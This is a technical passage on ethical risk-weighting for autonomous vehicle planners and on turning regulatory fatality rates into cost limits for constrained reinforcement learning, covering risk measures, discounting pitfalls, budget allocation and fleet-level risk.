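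Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, his dissertation, gives the full score. With its terms regrouped, it is

$$J = w_B\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (1-r_i)R_i \;+\; w_E\,\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}|R_i-R_j| \;+\; w_M\,\tilde H_{\max}$$

The first term is the average risk to the $n$ road users, and minimising it also minimises the total risk. The second is the average difference in risk between pairs of people. The third is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however improbable, scaled down so that it does not dominate the other terms. The weights $w$ set the importance of each term. $r_i$ reduces how much the risk to a person counts if they are responsible for the danger, such as a cyclist who ignores a red light. It must stay below 1, since at 1 that person's risk would drop out of the average, and above 1 the planner would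 gain by endangering them.

Each term gives strange results when used alone. Minimising total risk means choosing a 50 per cent chance of the greatest harm to one person over a 50 per cent chance of moderate harm (0.6) to each of two people. Considering only equality means choosing certain disaster for both people over a slight risk to one. Using only the worst-off term means choosing certain injury to both people (0.6 and 0.5) over a 50 per cent chance of the greatest harm to each. Geisslinger presents this last result as a fault, but if the greatest harm is death, many people would also choose the injuries.

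To set the weights, he asked volunteers to choose between pairs of such options without knowing which person they would be. The 247 usable sets of answers gave average weights of 53.5 per cent for total risk, 34.7 for the worst-off and 11.7 for equality. Most volunteers were men in their twenties, mainly from Germany, and they disagreed widely. The survey also appears to have measured harm without the scaling that the planner applies, so a weight of 0.35 may not mean the same thing in the planner as in the survey.

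Geisslinger then ran the planner through 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, many of them designed to be dangerous. The table shows the total harm from all collisions for each quantity the planner minimised.

| What the planner minimised | Harm to its own vehicle's occupants | Harm to everyone else | Pedestrians' and cyclists' part of that | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk terms | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
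| Occupants' risk only | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Differences in risk only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Greatest harm only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| All three, with survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |

The combined planner cut harm to pedestrians and cyclists by more than half compared with the selfish one, while slightly increasing harm to the occupants. But minimising total risk alone did almost as well for pedestrians and cyclists and slightly better overall, so the other two terms added little in this test. Minimising the greatest harm was worse for pedestrians and cyclists than the selfish planner, even though it is meant to protect the worst-off. This approach ignores probability, so the planner will accept likely collisions to avoid a slightly worse one that would almost never happen.

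The other road users in the simulation follow fixed paths and never react, so if a vehicle slows down, a driver who would have braked in real life may hit it from behind. For the same reason, Geisslinger could not test the responsibility term.

### When no option is safe enough

The planner also has a threshold, the maximum acceptable risk $R_{\max}$. It discards every trajectory whose risk exceeds $R_{\max}$ and picks the best of the rest, weighing risk against speed and comfort. If every trajectory exceeds the threshold, it chooses among them on risk alone. The vehicle therefore always has a trajectory to follow, which is sensible in an emergency, but that trajectory may exceed $R_{\max}$.

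In one demonstration, a vehicle is stuck behind a slow scooter with trucks approaching. It overtakes when there is no risk threshold but waits when $R_{\max} = 10^{-7}$, although no rule mentions overtaking. The planning horizon has to be long enough, because with a horizon of one second instead of two, the planner could fail to detect the danger until the manoeuvre had begun.

Tightening the threshold reduced harm only up to a point. Total harm with the combined planner fell from 15.21 without a threshold to 12.00 at $R_{\max} = 10^{-5}$, then rose to 12.73 at $10^{-6}$. Geisslinger attributes the rise to the unresponsive traffic, which makes slowing down dangerous. In a version without the risk terms, average risk was lowest at $10^{-4}$ and higher at both stricter settings, probably because a very strict threshold more often rejects every trajectory, and that version then chooses without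 regard to risk. The threshold barely changed who suffered the harm, so it cannot replace a limit for each group.

*Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* (2023), a follow-up paper, makes a first attempt to derive an accepted risk by comparing automated vehicles with other kinds of transport. Its main finding, that lower thresholds can reduce risk, holds over part of the range.

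The value of $R_{\max}$ in the scooter example was an illustration. It is not comparable with the $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour in the EU footnote, because it limits the risk of serious injury during a plan lasting about two seconds. A vehicle that ran at this threshold for an hour would carry out 1,800 such plans and accumulate a serious-injury risk of $1.8 \times 10^{-4}$.

### Age, sex and other personal features

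Germany's transport minister appointed a commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and others to write ethical rules for driverless vehicles. Rule 9 of the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) strictly prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. In *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview with his university, TUM, commission member Christoph Lütge explains that a vehicle may not choose between a child and an older person because human dignity is inviolable.

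Geisslinger and colleagues comply by leaving personal features out of their harm model. Designers who use reinforcement learning have to be more careful, because a policy can learn from outcomes to treat people differently according to these features. Goodall cites figures showing that a 70-year-old is three times as likely as a 20-year-old to die in a crash, and a woman 28 per cent more likely than a man. If the shuttle's simulator reproduced these differences and the cost was based on deaths, the shuttle could reduce its cost by steering towards young men, even with no reference to age or sex in its code.

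The designers can avoid this by giving every simulated pedestrian the same standard body when they calculate harm. They should also swap a child for an adult in otherwise identical emergencies and check that the shuttle responds the same way. The rule still allows the shuttle to slow down near a school, where children may run into the road.

The commission's list of personal features does not rule out extra care around cyclists, since riding a bicycle is not a feature of that kind. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), written by an expert group advising the European Commission, recommends that vehicles behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists where this is necessary to give them equal protection. Other features are harder to classify. Goodall imagines a vehicle that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet.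 Minimising harm means hitting the rider who took the precaution of wearing one.

### Rights are not budgets

Rule 9 also prohibits offsetting victims against one another and forbids people who create traffic risks from sacrificing people who are not involved. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving refers to a 2006 judgment in which Germany's constitutional court rejected a law allowing the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner, because killing the passengers to save people on the ground would have treated the passengers as mere instruments. On this view, any limit that allows bystanders to be sacrificed is unacceptable, whether it is one per thousand trips or one per ten million.

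A right against all risk would be unworkable, because every moving vehicle puts bystanders at some risk. The commission accepts this and permits unavoidable residual risk if automated driving does less harm than human driving. It also suggests that a program that minimises the number of victims might be justified, and respect individual rights, if it reduced the risk to every road user equally. Before anyone knew who the victims would be, such a program would have been in everyone's interest, including theirs. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance.

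Designers can write a weaker version of this condition as a constraint. If $R_i(\pi)$ is person $i$'s risk under the new policy and $R_i(\pi_0)$ is their risk in existing traffic, the constraint is

$$R_i(\pi) \le R_i(\pi_0) \quad \text{for every person } i$$

This resembles the French GAMAB principle without the word "globally", so a benefit to one person cannot offset a loss to another. In Geisslinger's simulations, the combined planner meets this requirement for groups. Compared with the reference planner, which had no risk terms, it reduced harm to its occupants by 23 per cent and to pedestrians and cyclists by 81 per cent. The planner that minimised only differences in risk fails, because its own occupants suffered more harm than under the reference planner. None of the planners reduced risk "in equal measure", and it is hard to see how any real policy could.

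The German commission allows general programming to reduce injuries, subject to the condition about everyone's risk, but refuses to infer that a vehicle may sacrifice one person to save several. Geisslinger writes that letting one person's benefit outweigh another's risk is explicitly in line with the commission, which is too generous a reading.

Designers can enforce an absolute prohibition most easily when it names a recognisable act. They can stop the shuttle from mounting the pavement by removing that action from its options, just as the ships with masked actions could not choose an illegal turn. A ban on sacrificing bystanders is harder to encode. Designers could approximate it by forbidding any swerve that puts an uninvolved person at higher risk than braking in lane would, but someone would still have to decide whether a pedestrian waiting at the kerb counts as "uninvolved". The commission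 could not agree on what a vehicle should do when several people are already in imminent danger and it can save only some of them.

### Consent and harms with no common unit

Consent is difficult to express as a cost because one person's agreement cannot make up for another's refusal. A planner that makes ten decisions a second cannot ask everyone before each one. Geisslinger suggests people could instead consent to the principles and weights. This is more realistic, but 247 volunteers cannot consent on behalf of a town, and thousands of residents are unlikely to agree unanimously. Public deliberation can make a limit more legitimate without giving each person a veto. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) proposes a weaker requirement than consent, that a vehicle's decisions account for the risk from each road user's own perspective.

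Adding up different harms requires a common unit, and the choice of unit can hide judgements about how those harms compare. Goodall reproduces an example from a Google patent in which hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and interfering with a planned right turn has a magnitude of 50. Under these illustrative figures, interfering with 2,000 turns is as bad as hitting one pedestrian. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately avoid deciding whether death is worse than a lifelong disabling injury, but because their model uses the probability of an injury that is serious or worse, it gives a broken thigh and a death the same weight.

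Constrained reinforcement learning lets designers set separate limits on deaths, serious injuries and property damage without stating an exchange rate between them. The limits still imply exchange rates, which designers can work out from the penalties that training finds for each type of harm. They should check the ratio of the penalty for a death to the penalty for a serious injury, because an absurd value suggests that at least one limit is wrong.

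The German commission instead ranks some harms. Its rule 7 puts human life above animals and property, so a vehicle should hit a parked car rather than injure a person. The commission admits that this ranking can fail when damaging property could also hurt people, as with a road tanker full of oil or part of a city's power supply.

### Adjustable moral settings

Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, do not think a machine can reason morally, and they describe dignity as "not computable". They aim instead for a vehicle whose behaviour people find acceptable. In their approach, every road user has a claim to safety, and a weight called a valence makes some claims stronger than others. People then choose a "profile", the rule for settling conflicts between claims.

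Their vehicle uses a Markov decision process in which, during normal driving, the valences change the penalties for getting too close to people. If every action would lead to a collision, the vehicle uses the profile to choose between them. A utilitarian profile minimises the weighted sum of expected harm, while an egalitarian one also penalises unequal harm. The contractarian profile, based on John Rawls's theory of justice, minimises the largest expected harm while keeping everyone else's below a danger threshold. It also requires the vehicle to keep obeying traffic law and to protect people who had no part in creating the danger, for example by never driving on the pavement. Evans and colleagues would set the threshold from detailed crash data, which they say are not widely available.

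This flexibility is useful because moral views differ. But Evans and colleagues list age groups and genders among the possible criteria for valences, and one of their examples gives special protection to a child. Rule 9 prohibits such distinctions in Germany. Designers could fix the prohibitions first and let the profile affect only the choice among the remaining actions.

They also have to decide who may change the setting. Geisslinger and colleagues cite research showing that passengers have an incentive to ride in vehicles that protect them regardless of the harm to others. In the simulations, the selfish planner caused more than twice as much harm to pedestrians and cyclists as the combined one. If passengers chose the profile, people outside the vehicle would have the most to lose from a selfish choice and no say in it.

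## Choosing a risk measure and converting a published rate into a training limit

The shuttle's designers now have a published limit and constraint functions that record costs, but they cannot start training yet. The total cost varies from trip to trip with the traffic, so they must choose a single number, called a risk measure, that summarises all the possible totals, and apply the limit to that. They must also convert the limit, because regulators count deaths per hour of operation, while a training program counts costs per simulated trip.

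### Four risk measures

Let $C$ be the total cost of one trip. A constrained Markov decision process normally limits its expected value:

$$\mathbb{E}[C] \le d$$

A chance constraint limits the probability that the cost exceeds some amount $b$:

$$\Pr(C > b) \le \delta$$

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst trips, where $\alpha$ is the share of trips that count as the worst:

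$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} q(u)\,du \le d$$

Here $q(u)$ is the cost that a share $u$ of trips do not exceed. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) estimates CVaR for the worst 10 per cent by running 100 trips and averaging the ten highest costs. A worst-case limit is stricter than any of these, since it requires $C \le d$ on every possible trip.

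Two invented policies show how the measures differ. Policy A incurs a cost of 10 on 10 per cent of trips, perhaps by scraping a bollard. Policy B incurs a cost of 1,000 on 0.1 per cent of trips, perhaps by hitting a pedestrian. All their other trips have zero cost.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of any cost | 10% | 0.1% |
| CVaR, worst 1% of trips | 10 | 100 |
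| Worst case | 10 | 1,000 |

A limit on expected cost treats policies A and B alike. A 1 per cent limit on the chance of any cost rejects only A. A limit of 50 on the average cost of the worst 1 per cent of trips rejects only B, whose average is 100 because a tenth of those trips cost 1,000 and the rest cost nothing. A limit of 50 on the worst-case cost also rejects only B.

The choice of $\alpha$ matters a great deal with CVaR. Over the worst 10 per cent of trips, A and B both average 10, so CVaR cannot separate them either. A share of 10 per cent is reasonable for benchmarks with frequent costs, but a designer worried about rare disasters needs a much smaller share.

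A policy can meet a limit on expected cost and still exceed that limit in most episodes. *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, 2023) gives an example with two steps. At each step, the system can either move, which earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1, or stay put, with no reward or cost. With a limit of 1.8, the best policy moves with probability 0.9 at each step. Its expected cost is exactly 1.8, but in 81 per cent of episodes it moves twice and incurs a cost of 2.

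Tetteh and Fleming looked for this problem in five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks, using the customary limit of 25. The average cost of the worst 10 per cent of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. The evidence against expected-cost limits is weaker than these figures suggest, because eight of the nine reported combinations of algorithm and task also exceeded the limit on average. The exception was an algorithm called CPO on one task, where the mean cost was 19 but the worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. It also earned a reward of only 2.9, compared with about 25 for the best algorithms on that task.

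Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, object to measuring risk by either the average or the worst case. They doubt that a passenger would be happy to hear that a car does not crash on average, and they point out that a car whose goal is never to crash would never leave the garage. They think chance constraints suit yes-or-no events such as collisions, but do not measure how far a cost exceeds the threshold. Policy B would still pass the 1 per cent chance limit if its accidents cost a million each.

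For a single yes-or-no event, three of the four measures give equivalent limits. If a trip has cost 1 with probability $p$ and cost 0 otherwise, its expected cost is $p$, its chance of any cost is $p$, and its CVaR is $p/\alpha$ as long as $p$ is no greater than $\alpha$. The three disagree when harms differ in size or can happen several times in a trip, so designers who combine scraped bollards and injured pedestrians into one cost have to choose the measure carefully.

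Software built for expected costs can also enforce a chance constraint, as Geibel and Wysotzki showed for the probability of entering a dangerous state. *Deep reinforcement learning driven inspection and maintenance planning under incomplete information* (Andriotis and Papakonstantinou, 2020) applies the same method to the total cost of maintaining ageing structures, by recording a cost of 1 at the end of each run if the total exceeded a threshold.

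### Which measure the law suggests

Laws rarely name a risk measure, but their wording often suggests one. A rate, such as the EU footnote's deaths per hour, is an expected cost. The French GAMAB principle also suggests an expected cost, since the word "globally" allows a comparison of total harm.

"Unreasonable risk" is more open to interpretation. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assured the safety of its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. It notes that safety analysts often define risk as "expected harm". By that definition, a risk is unreasonable when the expected harm is too high, but the phrase also allows a limit on the chance of a disaster.

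A maximum probability for a named event is a chance constraint. Aviation's "extremely improbable" is an example. The aviation guidance allows higher probabilities for less severe failures, so it amounts to a separate chance constraint for each level of severity. HSE's limits on annual risk of death are also chance constraints, one for each person.

Flat prohibitions suggest a worst-case limit. The EU's valet parking rules are an example of what Nolte and colleagues call absolute safety. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) likewise separates "budget" tasks, which permit some cost, from "binary" tasks, in which a trained policy must never break the constraint.

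According to Majumdar and Pavone, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, changed its guidelines in 2014 to replace value at risk with CVaR, a tail measure. Value at risk is the cost that only the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes exceeds. For policy B, the value at risk at 1 per cent is zero because more than 99 per cent of trips cost nothing, so a bank with losses like B's would have looked riskless under the old measure. Majumdar and Pavone think regulators may one day require approved risk measures for robots too.

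The societal risk curves mentioned in ARIA's call for proposals also limit the tail, through a series of chance constraints. CVaR is more compact, but it lets a lower probability of one size of disaster offset a higher probability of another.

### How the measure can change the decision

*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) adds risk measures to the ranked rulebooks that Censi and colleagues proposed for driverless vehicles. Each rule gets its own measure and threshold, and any risk below the threshold counts as zero. This stops the vehicle from sacrificing all the lower-ranked rules for a tiny improvement on the highest-ranked one.

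In the paper's example, a vehicle travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. The chance that someone will enter the road whatever the vehicle does is 0.1 per cent. There is a further 0.9 per cent chance that someone will cross if the vehicle slows down at all, because they think it is giving way, and a further 1 per cent chance if it brakes hard. The cost of a collision is the square of the impact speed in metres per second. Avoiding collisions ranks first and lane keeping second. Traffic flow and passenger comfort rank below both, with no order between them.

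| Trajectory | Chance of collision | Expected collision cost | Worst collision cost | Other rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed and lane | 0.1% | 0.225 | 225 | None |
| Slow gently | 1% | 1.75 | 175 | Traffic flow |
| Brake to a stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | Traffic flow, comfort |
| Keep speed, move 1 m sideways | 0 | 0 | 0 | Lane keeping |

Any of the four trajectories can be best, depending on the rulebook's risk measures and limits. If the rulebook allows a 0.1 per cent chance of collision, the vehicle should keep its speed and lane, since this breaks no other rule. If the limit on that chance is any stricter, the vehicle should brake to a stop, or move sideways if the lane rule allows a one-metre deviation. If the rulebook limits worst-case collision cost to 175 and has a strict lane rule, the vehicle should slow gently.

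Expected cost and worst case also rank the first two trajectories in opposite orders. Slowing gently makes a collision less severe but ten times as likely, so it has the higher expected cost and the lower worst case. CVaR favours slowing only if it covers about the worst 0.13 per cent of outcomes or fewer. (Wongpiromsarn labels CVaR by the share of outcomes left out, so the worst 10 per cent has a level of 0.9, whereas Tetteh and Fleming write 0.1.)

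The probabilities are invented, and moving sideways looks risk-free only because the example has no oncoming traffic. Wongpiromsarn based the example on a crash in Romania in which a car swerved around a person who had fallen in the road and hit an oncoming vehicle. Still, it shows that a regulator who sets a threshold without naming the measure leaves much of the decision to the manufacturer. The regulator's intended measure may also be hard to compute. Wongpiromsarn notes that existing planning algorithms for rulebooks work only with expected values, and only for rules whose penalties add up over time.

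### From deaths per hour to a limit per trip

Suppose the company adopts the EU footnote's figure of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour, which the European Commission based on accident data for ordinary vehicles. The table converts this rate into a limit on collisions for the shuttle's policy.

| Step | Assumption | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Start with the published rate | The footnote's figure suits this service | $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour |
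| Convert deaths to collisions | One collision in 100 kills someone | $10^{-5}$ collisions per hour |
| Take the policy's share | Half the budget goes to the driving policy and half to everything else that can fail | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ collisions per hour |
| Convert hours to trips | A trip lasts half an hour | $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$ collisions per trip |
| Convert trips to steps | The policy acts ten times a second, making 18,000 steps | About $1.4 \times 10^{-10}$ collisions per step |

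The policy is therefore allowed one collision in 400,000 trips. With a cost of 1 for each collision, $d$ is $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$. At a rate this low, the expected number of collisions per trip is almost equal to the probability of a collision, so the same figure could be used as $\delta$. Only the first figure in the table comes from the regulator, and it is not binding. The company has to justify all the other assumptions itself.

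The figure of one death per 100 collisions is illustrative. If the true figure were one in 1,000, the collision limit would be ten times higher. Training can also change this ratio, because the limit counts all collisions equally, however severe. Suppose the policy learns to avoid slow bumps but still occasionally hits people at full speed, so that one collision in 20 is fatal. The shuttle could then meet its collision limit and still kill five times as many people as the company intended.

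Separate limits for different severities reduce this problem. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) uses a "quantitative risk norm", which sets a minimum average time between accidents for each level of severity, with impact speed as a proxy for severity. Dividing the average time between encounters with pedestrians by this minimum time gives the highest acceptable chance of an impact in one encounter.

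If a pedestrian steps out in front of the shuttle once every ten hours, and the policy may have one collision in 200,000 hours, the limit is

$$\frac{10}{200{,}000} = 5 \times 10^{-5} \text{ collisions per encounter}$$

The designers need this figure if their simulator is more dangerous than the real route. Most real trips are uneventful, so reproducing them in the simulator would waste much of the training time. If a pedestrian steps out on every simulated trip but on only one real trip in 20, the limit per simulated trip should be 20 times $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$, which is again $5 \times 10^{-5}$. This assumes that all the policy's collisions happen when a pedestrian steps out. Designers who forgot the adjustment would train to a limit 20 times stricter than they intended, and might conclude that no useful policy could meet it.

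An hourly limit also rewards delay. If the company calculated each trip's allowance from its actual duration, a shuttle that took an hour over a half-hour route would be allowed twice as many collisions on that trip. An operator could also lower its hourly collision rate by leaving empty shuttles switched on in the depot. To prevent both, the company can base the trip limit on the scheduled time and count only hours in service.

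### Spending the limit step by step

The figure per step is an average, so it would make a poor cap on the risk of each step. Steps on an empty road carry almost no risk, while those at a busy junction carry far more than $1.4 \times 10^{-10}$. A shuttle that had to stay below the average at every step might never cross the junction, even if its total risk for the trip was tiny.

A limit on the total has the opposite weakness. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy can meet it in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions. The proposed solution is a threshold for each step that depends on how much of the budget and how much time remain. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a simple version. The budget $\eta$ starts at $d$, and after each step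 the program updates it:

$$\eta_{t+1} = \frac{\eta_t - c_t}{\gamma}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and the algorithm multiplies each cost by it once for every step into the future. Without discounting, $\gamma$ is 1, and the program subtracts each cost from the remaining budget. The discounted total stays within $d$ exactly when no step's cost exceeds the remaining budget. This condition applies to every trip rather than to the average, so it turns an expected-cost limit into a worst-case one. The policy also needs the remaining budget as an input, so the designers have to add it to the state.

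This works well for a quantity such as seconds spent too close to a pedestrian. It does not work directly for collisions, because they are counted in whole numbers and the limit for the trip is only $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$. The designers could instead record the estimated probability of a collision at each step, much as Geisslinger's planner estimates risk along a trajectory. A shuttle that used $10^{-6}$ of its limit at a difficult junction would then have $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$ left for the rest of the trip. If the estimates were too low, the shuttle could exceed its limit even though the recorded total stayed within it.

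### The discounting error

Many algorithms use a discount factor of 0.99 per step. Tetteh and Fleming use it for their own algorithm, and so does *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021), which presents a method for keeping a policy safe from every starting state where that is possible. Over a long trip, the discount weights add up to about 100, so the discounted total mostly reflects the next few hundred steps, which for the shuttle is well under a minute of a half-hour trip.

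If the designers enter the trip limit as the discounted limit, they make a large mistake. Suppose that the chance of a collision is the same at each of the $N$ steps, and call it $p$. The true total is $Np$, or $18{,}000p$. The discounted total is

$$p\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^{N-1}) = p\,\frac{1-\gamma^N}{1-\gamma} \approx 100p$$

The algorithm will accept any policy for which $100p$ is at most $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$, so $p$ can be as high as $2.5 \times 10^{-8}$. Over 18,000 steps, that gives a collision risk of $4.5 \times 10^{-4}$ per trip, or about one collision in 2,200 trips. The limit is one in 400,000, so the risk could be 180 times too high. At one death per 100 collisions, the policy alone would cause deaths at 90 times the rate in the EU footnote, a rate meant to cover the whole driving system.

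Yang and *Feasible Actor-Critic* both give the formula that corrects the limit:

$$d_\gamma = d\,\frac{1-\gamma^N}{N(1-\gamma)}$$

For the shuttle, $d_\gamma$ is about $1.4 \times 10^{-8}$. For a benchmark with a limit of 25 over 1,000 steps, it is 2.5. A researcher who forgot this correction on the benchmark would soon notice costs far above 25. The same mistake on the shuttle would allow one collision in 2,200 trips, and a company could run it for months before noticing.

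The formula assumes that costs fall evenly over the trip, which Yang acknowledges is not strictly correct because many episodes have no costs early on. Suppose all the shuttle's risk comes from one junction, two minutes after departure. A collision there has a weight of $0.99^{1200}$, or about 6 in a million, when discounted to the start of the trip. Even the corrected limit would permit a collision risk of about 0.24 per cent per trip, nearly 1,000 times too high.

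Yang replies that the formula should be approximately right because the algorithm measures future cost from every state in its stored experience, not just from the start. The arithmetic supports this if the stored states are spread evenly over the trip. A collision at the junction has a weight close to 1 when measured from the steps just before it and close to 0 when measured from the start. Averaged over all 18,000 steps, its weight is about 1 in 180, which matches the correction factor of 180. This holds wherever the junction lies, except in the first few seconds. Designers should therefore check whether their algorithm applies the limit at the start of the trip or averages it over the states visited.

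A safer solution is not to discount costs at all. Andriotis and Papakonstantinou set the discount factor to 1 when they limit the chance that a structure fails, so the constraint applies to the probability of failure over the structure's whole life. A factor closer to 1 also helps. With 0.9999, the uncorrected limit for the shuttle would be about 2.2 times too loose, instead of 180 times. However, training becomes harder because the algorithm has to learn how an action affects costs thousands of steps later.

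The correction does not work for CVaR or a chance constraint, because it relies on averages, and the tail depends on how costs cluster within a trip. Tetteh and Fleming warn that the discounted costs used in training are not interchangeable with the whole-trip totals that evaluators measure. A designer who wants to limit the worst 1 per cent of trips should calculate the limit from undiscounted totals.

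### Dividing the budget

Giving half the collision budget to the driving policy was arbitrary, and the engineering standards offer little help in choosing a better share. ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise when a vehicle works as designed, suggests breaking down a limit for the whole vehicle into component requirements, but Werling and colleagues criticise it for being vague about how to do so. ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document on AI in vehicles, assumes that the breakdown has already been done.

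The other half of the budget has to cover very different causes. Ciuffo and colleagues list hardware and electronic failures, security attacks, and functional insufficiencies, which include sensors that work poorly in certain weather and designs that don't account for a situation. Engineers have well-established methods for estimating how often hardware fails, but little experience estimating the risk from attacks on automated vehicles. Attackers also choose when to act, so any share of the budget that the company reserves for attacks is largely a guess.

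An equal split, like the one aviation officials used for their 100 failure conditions, is simple but can be wasteful. If halving the risk from the brakes costs £10,000 and halving an equal risk from the driving policy makes every trip five minutes longer, the company should probably buy the better brakes and give the policy a larger share of the risk budget. The designers can divide the policy's share among separate hazards in the same way, by comparing the penalties that training assigns to their limits. Moving budget from hazards with low penalties to those with high ones improves the service without raising the total risk budget. It also moves risk towards the road users whose protection reduces the quality of service most, so the designers should keep the limits for each group of road users.

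Redundant components need much less of the budget, provided that they fail independently. Werling and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that brakes when at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times. Allowing for the small sample, Werling and colleagues estimate their failure probabilities as 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. The vehicle fails to brake if two or more sensors miss, so the probability is

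$$p_1p_2 + p_1p_3 + p_2p_3 - 2p_1p_2p_3 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-5}$$

Engineers who treated the vehicle as a black box would need about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, 100 times as much data as the calculation needs. But the example assumes that the sensors fail independently. If thick fog blinded both the camera and the laser sensor in one encounter in 10,000, this alone would add $10^{-4}$ to the probability, about nine times the calculated figure. A sample of 1,000 encounters would probably contain no such case. Ciuffo and colleagues allow manufacturers to divide a criterion into parts and validate each one only if the system's design supports a degree of independence between failures.

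After dividing the budget, the company has to combine the risks from the separate parts to show that the whole system is safe enough. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) multiplies the probability of a crash in each scenario by its consequences and by how often the scenario occurs, then adds the results over all the conditions for which the vehicle is designed. Ciuffo and colleagues also describe combining the risks from different scenarios into a global figure, but they warn that "simply adding residual risks up" can lead to wrong conclusions because these risks mostly arise in rare conditions.

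These positions are compatible if "simply" is the important word. Suppose an analysis lists ten hazards, each responsible for $10^{-8}$ deaths per hour, so the total equals the footnote's figure. If engineers measured one of these rates only in heavy rain, they must first multiply it by the share of hours in which it rains heavily. If "heavy rain" and "poor visibility" are both on the list, the total may count some crashes twice, though this errs on the safe side. Leaving out a hazard that nobody has thought of is more dangerous, because the total then looks complete but is too low. A company can keep part of its budget in reserve for this, though it has no good way to calculate how much.

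### Larger fleets

At a constant fatality rate, a larger fleet causes more deaths. The fleet of 1,000 shuttles described earlier would cause about 0.37 deaths a year at the footnote's limit. A fleet of 10,000 would cause about 3.7, even though each shuttle would be just as safe.

A town could instead limit total deaths. To average no more than one death in ten years, the 1,000 shuttles would need a rate of $2.7 \times 10^{-8}$ deaths per hour, and the 10,000 would need $2.7 \times 10^{-9}$. The company would then have to retrain its policy to a stricter limit whenever the fleet grew substantially. A limit on the rate is easier to administer and fairer to a successful operator. A limit on each resident's annual risk would be a compromise, since the permitted hourly rate would fall only where traffic increased.

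Fleet size also affects the choice of risk measure. Suppose each shuttle has a 0.6 per cent chance per year of an accident costing 1,000. One shuttle meets a 1 per cent chance constraint, but two independent shuttles together break it, because they have a 1.2 per cent chance of at least one accident. An operator could therefore get round the limit by registering each shuttle as a separate company. Majumdar and Pavone argue that a sensible measure should be subadditive, which means the risk of two robots together is never greater than the sum of their separate risks. Value at risk is not subadditive, since at the 1 per cent level it is zero for each shuttle and 1,000 for the pair. CVaR is subadditive, and at the same level it is 600 for each shuttle and about 1,004 for the pair.

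The pair's CVaR is well below 1,200 because two independent shuttles are unlikely to crash in the same year. But Majumdar and Pavone add that combining risks brings no such benefit when the risks rise and fall together, and every shuttle in a fleet usually runs the same policy. If an update makes that policy respond wrongly to cyclists at dusk, all 10,000 shuttles will have the same fault on the same evening. A limit on the average rate does not distinguish this from accidents scattered over many years, so a regulator who cares about the difference needs a separate limit on the harm the whole fleet could do in a short period.

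## Training a policy to meet the limit

The shuttle's designers have worked out a cost limit of one collision in 400,000 trips, or $d = 2.5 \times 10^{-6}$ per trip. Standard training methods work fairly well with limits like the usual 25 unsafe steps per episode, but with a limit this small, the training data almost never show whether the policy is meeting it.

### A fine that adjusts itself

The usual approach, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, subtracts a fine for cost from the reward. The algorithm looks for the policy that maximises

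$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[C] - d\big)$$

Here $R$ and $C$ are the total reward and cost of a trip, and the multiplier $\lambda$ is the fine per unit of cost. The shuttle first runs a batch of trips with its current policy. The algorithm then changes the policy slightly to increase reward minus fines, and updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \kappa\,(\hat C - d)\big)$$

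$\hat C$ is the average cost per trip in the batch, and $\kappa$ sets the size of each update to the multiplier. With the benchmark limit of 25 and a $\kappa$ of 0.01, an average cost of 40 raises the multiplier by 0.15, which increases the penalty for unsafe steps. An average cost of 20 lowers it by 0.05. Training settles when the average cost equals the limit, or when it stays below the limit with the multiplier at zero.

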